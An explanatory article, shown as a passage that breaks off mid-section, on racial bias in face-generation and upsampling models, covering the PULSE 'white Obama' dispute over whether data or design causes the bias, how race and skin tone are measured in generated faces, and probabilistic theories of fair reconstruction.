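# Racial bias in face-generation and upsampling models: the evidence, the dispute over its causes, and the case for demographic audits

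## The white Obama image and the dispute over its cause

Face-generation models are AI systems that produce realistic pictures of human faces. Some invent a face from random numbers or a written prompt, and others alter a photograph that a user supplies. Upsampling models, also known as super-resolution models, turn a small, blurry picture into a large, sharp one by inventing detail the original lacks. All these kinds of model have produced white faces too often or lightened the skin of the people they depict. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters in practice because a company that blames its training photographs will collect new ones, while one that blames its algorithm may not.

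The best-known case began on 19 June 2020, when the programmer Denis Malimonov announced Face Depixelizer, an easy-to-run version of PULSE, an upsampler that five researchers at Duke University had written. A day later a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, which most people could still recognise, and it produced a sharp picture of a white man. Pixelated photographs of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actress Lucy Liu came out as white women. Vice reported that Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, ran PULSE on his own computer and found the same problem, so Malimonov's version was not the cause. VentureBeat also reported images of a blond Samuel L. Jackson and a white Muhammad Ali.

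People share striking failures more than dull successes, and a handful of pictures cannot show how often PULSE fails. But PULSE's developers acknowledged on the project's page that it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)...* (2020). They thought it had probably inherited this bias from the photographs used to train its face generator, though they allowed that unknown factors might be involved.

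### How a model makes a face

PULSE relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to push D(G(z)) toward 0 and the generator to push it toward 1. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the design, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

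Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that, in theory, GAN training ends when the generator's images follow the same distribution as the training photographs. A generator trained on a collection with 10% Black faces would then make a Black face one time in ten. Real GANs often don't match the training distribution. A generator can make convincing faces of the common kinds but leave out some of the rarer ones, a failure called mode collapse.

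Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes as the state of the art across many tasks. They don't use a discriminator. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to photographs step by step until little of the picture remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes coarse structure forming first and fine detail later. A written prompt can steer this process through guidance. One common form, which *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives, blends the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Giving more weight to the prediction with the prompt makes the images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

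Neither design requires information about race. The network processes pixels, and the share of white faces it produces results from the photographs it was trained on and the many choices its engineers made about how to train it.

### Why one blurred face has many correct answers

When software shrinks a photograph, each pixel of the small version is a weighted average of many pixels in the original. The original values cannot be recovered from the average alone. If four pixels average 100, for example, all four may be 100, or two may be 50 and two 150. In its hardest tests, PULSE turned images of 16 by 16 pixels into images of 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 output pixels for every input pixel. A vast number of different faces fit such an input, and they may differ in race, because a light-skinned face in dim light can leave much the same pixels as a darker face in bright light.

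Older upsamplers handled the ambiguity badly in another way, by producing blurry faces. Developers trained them on pairs of small and large photographs, and penalised the squared difference between the model's output and the true large photograph. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows why this causes blur. The output with the lowest expected penalty is the average of all the realistic images that fit the input, weighted by how often each occurs in the data, and an average of many sharp faces is blurry. The paper proposed searching for any single realistic face that matches the input when shrunk, rather than trying to recover the original.

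### PULSE step by step

Menon and colleagues trained no model of their own. They took a finished generator, StyleGAN, from the chip company NVIDIA, and kept it fixed. Its makers, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, had trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 face photographs that they had gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They warned that the set inherited all the biases of that site. PULSE then searches among the faces StyleGAN can make:

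1. Pick a random starting point z, a list of 512 numbers that lies on a sphere.
2. Run the generator to get a face G(z), and shrink that face to the size of the input.
3. Measure how far the shrunken face differs from the input, pixel by pixel. This is the downscaling loss.
4. Shift z slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, put it back on the sphere, and repeat for 100 steps.
5. Accept the face if the remaining difference is within a small tolerance.

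The search is for a z on the sphere that satisfies ‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ ≤ ε, where I is the blurry input, DS is the shrinking operation and ε is the tolerance. It took about five seconds on one graphics processor.

PULSE keeps the faces realistic by searching only on the surface of the sphere. A generator like StyleGAN learns from random inputs, and random inputs with 512 dimensions are almost all about the same distance from zero. The squares of 512 standard normal numbers add up to roughly 512, so the distance is close to √512, or about 22.6. Earlier methods tried to keep the search near likely inputs by penalising distance from zero, but this pulled it toward the centre, where random inputs hardly ever fall.

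PULSE's implementation is slightly looser than the formula. StyleGAN turns z into a second list of numbers and feeds identical copies of it to 18 layers of the network. Menon and colleagues found that searching over z alone could not match most inputs, so they let the 18 copies differ and added a penalty that grows with the angles between them. As a result, PULSE can produce a somewhat wider range of faces than StyleGAN does on its own. This is weak evidence against the idea that the search restricted PULSE to an unusually white subset of the faces StyleGAN can generate.

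The loss does not account for who the person is, so a white face and a Black face that shrink to the same pixels score the same, and PULSE returns whichever one the search reaches. AI Weirdness' *Depixellation? Or hallucination?* uses a plush giraffe to illustrate that PULSE will invent a human face to match any pixelated picture.

### Where bias can enter

A bias toward white faces can arise or grow at any stage, from assembling the training photographs to generating the finished picture.

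| Place | What it covers | How it could favour white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The photographs, and how people chose them | Few photographs of Black people, so few Black faces to imitate |
| Architecture | The layout and size of the network | Too little capacity to represent rarer faces well |
| Training objective | The score that training raises or lowers | A GAN's contest can leave out rare kinds of face |
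| Reconstruction objective | What an upsampler seeks when many faces fit the input | A rule that returns the likeliest kind of face gives the majority every time |
| Generation settings | Choices at the moment of use | Truncation, which pulls every face toward the average face |
| Product layer | What a company adds around the model | Hidden rewriting of prompts, or filters that block some images |

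StyleGAN has a generation setting called truncation. Karras and colleagues show that stronger truncation makes all faces converge on the "mean" face of FFHQ. An engineer who wants cleaner pictures can therefore make the output less diverse without changing the data or the network.

In these debates, "the objective" can refer to either of two rows in the table. StyleGAN's training objective, applied before PULSE existed, was to generate faces that the discriminator could not distinguish from real photographs. PULSE's reconstruction objective is to find any face that matches the low-resolution input. Someone who says that the objective caused the white Obama may mean that StyleGAN never learned to make enough Black faces, or that it learned to make them and PULSE's search failed to pick one.

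The distinctions matter because similar disparities can require different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2021) give two invented examples in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, adds more women's records, and sees it improve. A co-worker finds that his hiring model gives women lower scores and also adds more women's records, but sees no change because the human ratings it learns from are unfair. Both datasets would then pass a simple count of men and women, but only the medical model would work.

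### Was it the data?

On 21 June, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased," in a tweet reproduced in Synced (2020). He said PULSE made everyone look white because the network had learned from FFHQ, which contains mainly pictures of white people. He predicted that exactly the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

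Many readers took LeCun to mean that data is the only source of bias, which he denied the next day. According to Andrey Kurenkov's chronology for The Gradient, *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), LeCun replied that he would have written "only" if he had meant it, and that in this particular work "the bias clearly comes from the data". He then listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features a system uses, the architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the system.

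Besides his narrow claim about PULSE, he made a broader one about the source of bias. Engineers designed the features of older systems by hand and could introduce prejudice that way. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, so he argued that data is now the primary source of bias. He preferred to fix this by equalising how often each category appears during training. The researcher Alex Rubinsteyn answered that equalising is also an algorithmic choice. Maxim Raginsky pointed out that researchers explain everything else about learning as an interaction of architecture, data, algorithm and loss function, and asked why bias should be the exception.

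The Senegal example is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle what happens with a mixed collection such as FFHQ. A network trained only on Senegalese faces has nothing else to imitate, so almost any design would produce Senegalese faces. With a mixed collection, the harder question is whether the system reproduces the proportions in its data. If 70% of the photographs show white people, it might return white faces 70% of the time, or 95%. Researchers call the excess in the second case amplification, and it needs a cause beyond those proportions. The data could therefore be necessary for the white Obama without being the whole explanation. Testing this would require retraining the system on several different mixes, which none of the participants had done when they argued in June 2020.

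The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's method of selecting faces. He ran his own search on the same StyleGAN with the same pixelated Obama, and got more faces that did not look white. His pictures show that StyleGAN could still make such faces after training on FFHQ. But his main change was to start from different random points, and PULSE also starts at random. When Menon and colleagues repeated their own search from many starting points, it seemed to make no difference. Klingemann also warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples. He said that all the faces that fit the pixels are equally "correct", which is true as far as the pixels go but does not settle how often a fair method should return each kind of face.

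The researchers Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White suggested a second explanation, mode collapse. FFHQ is more diverse than PULSE's results suggest, and the gap would be explained if the GAN had dropped some of the dataset's rarer faces. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that mode collapse may have made the bias in the data worse. In their revised paper, they lean toward StyleGAN as the main source of the bias because random samples from it show white faces far more often than others. This points to the generator, but FFHQ and the GAN's training both shaped the generator, so the evidence doesn't show whether LeCun or those who suspected mode collapse were right.

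El Mahdi El Mhamdi pointed to the loss function. He wrote that a system trained on the whole American population with a squared-error loss would make almost everyone look white, while an absolute-error loss might make more people look Black. He may have the two losses backwards. Squared error favors the mean of the candidate faces, and absolute error favors the median. If seven in ten candidates are white, the median brightness of a pixel will tend to fall among the white faces, while the mean moves at least some way toward the others. His general point still holds, because the same photographs give different faces under different losses. But it does not describe PULSE, which uses its loss only to compare shrunken images.

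LeCun had a good case on the narrow question, though "clearly" was too strong. A generator cannot imitate faces that were rare in its training data, and the PULSE paper also named the dataset as a suspected cause.

### The case that model design matters

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, published the fullest reply to LeCun's broader claim a year later, in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021). The paper does not deny that the problem starts with skewed data. Most real datasets have a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, and models make more mistakes on the rare ones. When the tail contains a racial minority, this ordinary weakness of machine learning becomes a fairness problem.

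She argues that fixing the data is not enough. To rebalance a dataset, engineers have to know in advance which characteristics matter, and they need complete labels for those characteristics and every proxy for them. They seldom have either for large image collections, and different datasets use different racial categories. Some imbalance will therefore remain, and design choices determine how much harm it does. She cites experiments in which techniques that protect the privacy of training data reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces. She and her colleagues also found that compressing a network disproportionately hurt rarer groups. The length of training can matter too, because networks learn rare features late and may not learn them if training stops early.

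All of this evidence concerns classifiers, and Hooker's article doesn't test a face generator. Making more errors on dark-skinned faces is a different failure from seldom generating them. Her examples do show skewed data and design choices causing harm together, so blaming one doesn't rule out the other. She also has a practical concern that if bias is framed as a data problem, as LeCun framed it, the people who design and train models can treat it as someone else's problem.

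### Harms, research habits and the task itself

Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, answered LeCun's first tweet the day he posted it. "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote, adding that many scholars had already tried to explain this. The exchange soon became a quarrel over LeCun's tone, and Gebru withdrew.

Gebru's term "harms" covers more than LeCun's "bias". LeCun was explaining why a program drew a white man, while Gebru was objecting to accounts of injury that consist only of such explanations. That same month, in a tutorial for the Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference, she argued that fairness is about society as well as about datasets and mathematics, and asked her colleagues to look at how widely people use their technology to marginalise others. Gebru (2024) maintains this position in *Beyond Fairness in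 Computer Vision*, where she says that the fairness research of the preceding six years helps with only a narrow segment of the harms. One can accept this and still think LeCun was right about FFHQ. Suresh and Guttag come close to this view when they say that LeCun's remark caused a row less because it was false than because it treated data as a finished object, cut off from the people and history that produced it.

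In *Power, Harms, and Data*, Loukides (2020) tries to illustrate a harm beyond bias. He argues that people pixelate faces to protect those in the picture, and that an upsampler that worked equally well for everyone would remove that protection from everyone. This does not describe PULSE, which generates a new face and cannot recover the original. The danger with PULSE is that somebody may mistake the generated face for that of the person in the picture.

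LeCun tweeted that bias has far more serious consequences in a deployed product than in an academic paper, and that engineers should worry about it more than researchers. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that research sets the norms engineers follow, and that failing to test PULSE on people of colour was astounding negligence. LeCun replied that he had never even hinted that research plays no role in setting norms.

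The history of PULSE supports Raji. The PULSE paper tested the model on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity photographs that is almost 90% white, and the search always found a match. Forty human raters gave its faces an average quality score of 3.60 out of 5, against 3.74 for real photographs. A program that turned every Black face white could have received nearly the same scores. Two of the researchers later explained, in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, that they had been undergraduates at the time. They had picked StyleGAN because it gave the best results and CelebA because everyone in the field used it, so they were following the field's norms. One programmer needed only a free online notebook to turn the paper into a public tool, a step that LeCun's distinction treats as a safeguard.

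Some researchers defended the use of flawed datasets, arguing that new methods can be compared with older ones only on the same pictures. That is a fair reason to report results on CelebA HQ, but it does not justify testing on that dataset alone. Menon and colleagues later tested PULSE on a more balanced set of faces and added a model card, a short document that lists a system's intended uses and known failings.

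Fabian Offert thought the whole task was a mistake. In *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution* (2020), he argues that a GAN can add detail to a blurred picture only by drawing on patterns in its training images, so its output is always partly hallucinated. The Duke team agreed, and described the face version in their model card as purely an art project and unsuitable for identifying anyone. Offert expected the police to use it regardless. He also asked why the team had chosen faces at all, given that their press release promised uses in medicine, astronomy and satellite imaging. A better dataset would not answer his objection, because a racially balanced upsampler would still give a blurred suspect the face of someone who does not exist. The objection is strongest for photographs of real people who are too blurred to recognise. It has little bearing on generators that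 invent faces from scratch, and Offert grants that games and films may be another matter.

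## How race is measured in faces that belong to no one

The argument over PULSE depends on how many of the training photographs show Black people and how many of the generated faces do. A generated face belongs to no real person, so researchers cannot ask how the person identifies, as they could in principle with a photograph. They therefore record perceived race, the category a human annotator or a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) assigns from appearance, or measure skin tone from the pixels. Both approaches produce errors, sometimes as large as the differences researchers are trying to explain.

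### What human annotators can agree on

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label faces as Black, white, neither, or impossible to determine. As a check, they gave the workers 1,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset that already had race labels. The workers' labels matched FairFace's 76% of the time. The workers confused Black and white least, so the researchers concentrated on those two groups. FairFace's labels also came from people looking at photographs, so the 76% measures agreement between two groups of observers, neither of which knew how the people in the pictures identify.

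Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, ran a similar test with generated faces. They asked eight text-to-image models for people of six races and showed 300 of the faces to 19 volunteers. The volunteers chose the race given in the prompt for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the white ones. They did far worse with the other three groups. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and chose Latino and Middle Eastern about equally often for Latino faces.

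Wei and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell these three groups apart by sight, so they merge them into one category, "Others". The test doesn't quite establish this, because it treats the prompt as the right answer. If a model is prompted for an Indian man but draws someone who looks Latino, a volunteer who answers "Latino" has made no mistake. Wei and colleagues noticed such faces in the output of two of their models. They also acknowledge that, with the groups merged, their audit could not detect a model that often draws Latino people and never draws Indians.

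Human judgments of how real a face looks need particular caution. Miller and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of white people. They suspected that the generated white faces look especially realistic because white faces dominate the training data. Maluleke's annotators also rated real white faces as more realistic than real Black ones. A study that asks people to discard unconvincing faces before counting the rest by race would therefore probably keep too many white ones, though these findings don't show that annotators misclassify race.

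### FairFace and its classifier

Annotators are slow and cost money, so most large studies use a classifier, very often the one that Kärkkäinen and Joo released with the FairFace dataset in 2021. FairFace contains 108,501 photographs of people who are not public figures, labeled by age, gender and race. The photographs are divided roughly equally among seven race categories (white, Black, Latino or Hispanic, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern).

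*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifier's average accuracy on FairFace is about 71%. Maluleke and colleagues trained their own classifier to choose between Black, white and neither, and it was 84% accurate. Wei and colleagues found that the FairFace classifier was 90% accurate on photographs from the Chicago Face Database after they reduced the classifier's categories to four.

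These figures can't be used to rank the classifiers, because fewer categories leave fewer ways to be wrong. Labeling an East Asian face Southeast Asian is an error with seven categories but not with four, because the four-category scheme merges the two groups. An average also hides which groups are misclassified. This matters because a study of Black and white faces can tolerate many mistakes between East and Southeast Asian ones.

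Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of classifier errors by testing upsamplers only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. This removes errors about the original faces, but the classifier can still mislabel the reconstructions. It also limits the test set to faces that are easy to classify.

### Classifiers on generated faces

All these accuracy figures come from tests on photographs. To test a classifier on generated faces, researchers usually put a race in the prompt and check whether the classifier returns the same one. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this with 1,832 faces that two recent models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". The FairFace classifier and CLIP, a general-purpose model that scores how well a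 picture fits a piece of text, each matched the prompt on race for 95–96% of the faces. DeepFace, a free face-analysis library, matched it for 88%.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) compared the same three on a curated set of images and also found FairFace strong on race, but CLIP struggled on that set. FairFace looks like the safest choice of the three, and a good score for CLIP on one set of images may not carry over to another.

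Even 95% may overstate the accuracy, because a model asked for a Black woman will probably draw an unmistakable one, whereas a prompt for "a person" can produce someone whose race is hard to judge. Wei and colleagues found lower figures when they added emotions to prompts that stated a race. FairFace classified 80% of the disgusted white faces as white, 72% of the angry ones and only 70% of the happy ones. It almost never confused white faces with Asian ones, so most of the misclassified faces probably ended up in "Others". An audit with errors like these would understate the share of white faces in a model's output.

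Some classifiers also fail much more often on particular groups. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested how well three of them identified gender, not race, in 26,400 faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion. When the newer version's prompt was for a Black woman, with no other trait specified, DeepFace and InsightFace each recognised a woman in 58.5% of the pictures, while FairFace did so in at least 95.5%. When the prompt was for an unhappy Black woman, InsightFace's figure fell to 1%. Anyone who used InsightFace to count Black women would miss nearly all the unhappy ones and might wrongly conclude that the generator had not produced them.

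### How small errors distort a small share

Suppose 4% of a generator's faces are Black. A classifier recognises 90% of them (its detection rate) and wrongly labels 5% of the other faces as Black (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 faces, it correctly labels 36 of the 40 Black faces and wrongly labels 48 of the other 960. In total it labels 84 faces as Black, or 8.4%, which is more than double the true share even though almost 95% of its labels are correct.

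In general:

reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04, the 4% we started with.

With these two error rates, the classifier overstates the share of any group that makes up less than a third of the faces and understates the share of any larger group. It therefore undercounts a white majority and overcounts a Black minority, which makes the generator appear more balanced than it is.

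*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) turns this correction into a method called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). A researcher classifies several batches of generated images, averages the share assigned to each class, and corrects the average using the classifier's known accuracy on each class. The variation between batches gives a confidence interval.

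To test CLEAM against reliable labels, Teo and colleagues had workers label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. On faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a share that was off by 4.98% of its true value. CLEAM cut the error to 0.62%. They also found that the fairness gains reported in three earlier papers, 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, were smaller than the measurement error without CLEAM.

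Teo and colleagues tested only gender and hair colour, with two classes each. Applying the correction to race requires a table showing how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others. The correction also depends on accurate error rates, especially for a rare group. If the false-positive rate in the example were really 3% on generated faces, but the researcher had measured 5% on photographs, the corrected share would be 1.7% instead of 4%.

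### Is it 4% or 10%?

Maluleke and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 random pictures from FFHQ, the set of photographs behind PULSE. The labels were 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. In *Analyzing Demographic Bias in Artificially Generated Facial Pictures*, Salminen and colleagues (2020) counted 10.1% of StyleGAN's generated faces as Black. Together, these figures suggest that the generator produced Black faces more than twice as often as they appeared in its training data, the opposite of what the mode-collapse explanation predicts.

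Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because with 1,000 photographs the margin of error around 4% is only about 1.2 percentage points either way. Truncation cannot explain it either, because pulling faces toward FFHQ's average should lower the Black share. The generator itself is also an unlikely explanation, because Maluleke's annotators again found about 4% when they labelled untruncated output from a later StyleGAN trained on FFHQ.

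The remaining possible explanation is a difference in measurement methods. With a detection rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 6.8% would turn a true 4% into a reported 10.1%. That false-positive rate is high, but not implausible for a rare group in a mixed set of faces. A difference in categories could also produce the gap without any classification errors. Maluleke's annotators put 27% of the photographs in the "neither" group, and a method that counted just under a quarter of those people as Black would also give 10.1%. Measurement differences could therefore explain the whole gap, but testing this would require running both methods on the same images.

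Until then, it is unsafe to compare the racial mix of training data from one study with the mix of output from another. If the two methods had been swapped, so that the photographs got the higher count, the same generator would have seemed to drop more than half of its Black faces. Maluleke's comparison is more trustworthy because the same annotators labelled both the photographs and the generated faces.

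### Skin tone, and what lighting does to it

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, do not try to identify race from images. They argue that racial categories depend on social context and that nobody can reliably infer them from appearance, whereas a program can measure skin tone in an image.

The usual starting point is CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences to the eye. It describes a colour by its lightness L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and by two further numbers, a* (green to red) and b* (blue to yellow). The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines two of these:

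ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A higher individual typology angle (ITA) means lighter skin. A patch of cheek with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an ITA of about 40°, which dermatologists class as intermediate. If dimmer light lowers the values for the same patch to L* = 55 and b* = 16, the ITA drops to about 17°, which counts as tan.

Researchers often convert such measurements to a scale. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and describes how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released, has ten tones and covers dark skin better. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, chose the Monk scale but found no automatic method reliable enough to apply it. They labelled 902 people by hand, using several photographs of each person where they could. Researchers can't compare photographs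 this way when a generated face appears in only one picture.

Kabbani and colleagues found that software for checking whether passport-style photographs are good enough to use gave lower scores for brightness and tonal range as skin got darker. This makes it hard to correct for lighting when measuring skin tone. Brightening every face to the same level, the obvious correction for dim lighting, would also erase the differences in skin tone.

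Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, corrects for lighting by estimating it from the background. His program evens out the contrast, takes the brightest background pixels as white, corrects the colours to match, and measures only the skin, leaving out eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. He reports that without this correction, the warm, cinematic lighting common in generated pictures makes skin measure darker and hides how light-skinned the output is. Make-up still distorts the results, because many of the generated women wore blush, which shifted their measured tone toward the darker end.

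Balestri aims to separate the effect of lighting from the skin's pigmentation. With a photograph, a researcher could check the result against the person's skin. A generated face belongs to no one, so its corrected tone is an estimate of how the face would look in neutral light if it were real, and there is no true value to test it against. The estimate is still useful for comparing two models under the same procedure.

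His results also show how much measures of skin tone and race can differ. DeepFace classed about 96% of the faces from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and about 97% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as white. Yet when prompted for "a person", Google's model produced faces with an average Monk skin-tone score of 5.1, compared with 3.5 for OpenAI's, where 10 is darkest. A count of races would miss that difference, while a skin-tone chart could make Google's output look more racially diverse than it was.

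Skin tone is the natural measure for testing whether an editing tool lightens people, provided the lighting stays fixed, but it is a poor substitute for race in claims about which groups appear at all. Maluleke and colleagues used race partly because skin tone alone does not separate FairFace's categories. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin tone, on FairFace and abandoned it because they found it inconsistent.

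### Compared with what?

A correct count still isn't a finding of bias. That requires a reference distribution, and the verdict can change with it. Take a generator that makes 4% of its faces Black:

| Reference distribution | Black share in the reference | Verdict on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, as Maluleke and colleagues labelled it | 4% | Matches the training data |
| World population, as Wei and colleagues estimate it | 16.9% | About a quarter of the expected share |
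| Equal shares of FairFace's seven categories | 14.3% | Less than a third of the expected share |
| Equal shares of four categories | 25% | About a sixth of the expected share |

The training data is the most useful of these baselines for finding causes, because only a comparison with it can reveal amplification. But that comparison can't show whether the result is acceptable, since a generator that faithfully copies a very white dataset will match its training data and still fail the other three comparisons.

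How skewed a model looks depends on the population it is compared with. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the world is white, so models that draw mostly white faces look extremely skewed against the world population. Some of the Western models, including FLUX and SANA, look less skewed when compared with the United States and Europe. Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, drew about 90% Asian faces, which is far above the world share but close to China's. The other Chinese models drew a smaller share of Asian faces than China's population contains. The world estimate is rough because no global statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues assigned most countries' populations to a single racial group and used census figures for mixed countries such as the United States.

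Nizam and Davis think that researchers should declare which reference they have chosen instead of looking for one correct reference. Their system lets a user choose equal shares, real-world statistics that a language model looks up with sources, or a custom mix, and then adjusts the prompts to match. They score the result by adding up the squared differences between the output and the target. Suppose a model draws 70% light-skinned, 20% medium and 10% dark-skinned people. The same pictures have an error of 0.207 against equal thirds and 0.015 against a target of 60%, 25% and 15%.

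Declaring the target makes the choice visible but doesn't make every target defensible, and Nizam and Davis don't claim that it does. A company could pick whichever reference makes its model look best. Equal shares aren't neutral, because they depend on how finely the categories are divided. FairFace has separate categories for East and Southeast Asians but only one for all Black people, so a generator that met an equal-shares target would produce twice as many faces from the two Asian categories combined as Black faces.

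## What probability theory says about reconstructing minority faces

For an upsampler, the natural reference distribution is the people in the blurred photographs. Each reconstruction either keeps a person's perceived race or changes it, so researchers can count the changes and see which groups they affect. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) responded to the white Obama image with a theory of fair reconstruction based on this idea, in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They agree that face datasets are skewed, but argue that reconstruction algorithms make the skew worse, even when the model has learned the proportions of its training data perfectly.

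### How 80% becomes 100%

Suppose 1,350 people use an upsampler, 1,080 from group A (80%) and 270 from group B (20%). Blurring turns each person's photograph into one of two inputs, A-like or B-like, which is only a weak clue to the person's group. In each group, two thirds of the photographs become the input typical of that group, and one third become the other.

| Blurred input | People from A | People from B | Chance that the person is from A |
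|---|---|---|---|
| A-like | 720 | 90 | 8/9 |
| B-like | 360 | 180 | 2/3 |

Most people with a B-like input belong to A, simply because A has four times as many members. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by weighting how typical the input is of each group by the size of the group:

Pr(A | B-like) = (1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 2/3

An upsampler optimized to get the group right as often as possible will therefore return an A face for both inputs. It will get the group right for 80% of people and wrong for every member of B.

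In this example, the model's prior matches its users, at 80% A and 20% B, and the model combines that prior with each input correctly. Yet A makes up 80% of the people and 100% of the reconstructed faces. The reconstruction objective alone causes this increase.

The objective can only amplify an imbalance that already exists. With an equal prior, the same upsampler would return A for A-like inputs and B for B-like inputs, and would be wrong for a third of each group. LeCun's preferred remedy, equalising how often each category appears in training, would therefore help here, even though the data does not cause the amplification.

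The result also depends on the amount of blur. The upsampler chooses B only when an input is more than four times as common in B as in A. If nine in ten people in each group gave the input typical of their group, the upsampler would be wrong for 10% of each group, and B would make up 26% of the reconstructed faces, more than its 20% share of the people. Choosing the most likely group therefore favours the majority when the blur is heavy, but not necessarily when it is light.

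Studies of classifiers have found the same pattern. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the measurements for each class follow a bell curve, even the best possible classifier predicts the majority class more often than it occurs. The size of this excess depends on how far apart the classes are and how unequal they are in size. In the extreme case, the classifier predicts the majority every time. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that assigning each person to their most likely group puts everyone in the largest group when the input carries no information, and causes no bias when prediction is perfect. Between these extremes, the bias cannot exceed the classifier's average error.

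### Drawing a face at random

Jalal and colleagues recommend posterior sampling, which draws a reconstruction at random in proportion to how probable it is given the input. In the example, it would return a B face for one in three B-like inputs and one in nine A-like inputs.

They implement it with Langevin dynamics, a procedure that starts from random noise and repeats a small step many times:

new x = x + γ ∇ log p(x | y) + √(2γ) ξ

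Here x is the current image, y is the blurred input and γ is the step size. The middle term moves the image toward one that is more probable given the input. The last term adds fresh random noise ξ, which keeps the image from getting stuck at a nearby peak of probability. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the chance of ending at any kind of face approaches its true probability given the input.

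Applied to the 1,350 people, the methods give these results on average:

| Method | Members of A given a B face | Members of B given an A face | B's share of the faces | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 0 of 1,080 | 270 of 270 | 0% | 80% |
| Posterior sampling, 80/20 prior | 200 of 1,080 (5/27) | 200 of 270 (20/27) | 20% | 70% |
| Posterior sampling, equal prior | 480 of 1,080 (4/9) | 120 of 270 (4/9) | 47% | 56% |

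Posterior sampling with the true prior is less accurate than always returning A, but B keeps its 20% share of the faces. Jalal and colleagues also propose a score on which posterior sampling does best. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the chance that a person gets a face from their own group, so it is infinite for a method that never gives members of B a face from B.

### Four definitions of fairness

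Jalal and colleagues define four kinds of fairness. In the formulas, x is the original face, x̂ is the reconstruction, y is the blurred input, and cᵢ and cⱼ are any two groups.

Representation demographic parity, or parity for short, requires every group to have the same chance of being reconstructed as itself:

Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x ∈ cᵢ) = Pr(x̂ ∈ cⱼ | x ∈ cⱼ)

Posterior sampling with an equal prior achieves parity, because it is right for 5/9 of each group. But parity does not restrict which group the wrong faces belong to. Laszkiewicz and colleagues give the example of a method that is right half the time for every group, but whose errors on all other groups produce faces from one favoured group. With seven groups of equal size, the favoured group would make up half the output.

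Proportional representation requires each group's share of the reconstructions to match its share of the people:

Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Pr(x ∈ cᵢ)

A method can meet this requirement and still treat individuals absurdly. Suppose it returns a B face for a third of the A-like inputs and for none of the B-like ones. It produces the right number of B faces, 270, but gives an A face to 240 of the 270 members of B.

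Conditional proportional representation prevents this by requiring the proportions to be right for every possible input:

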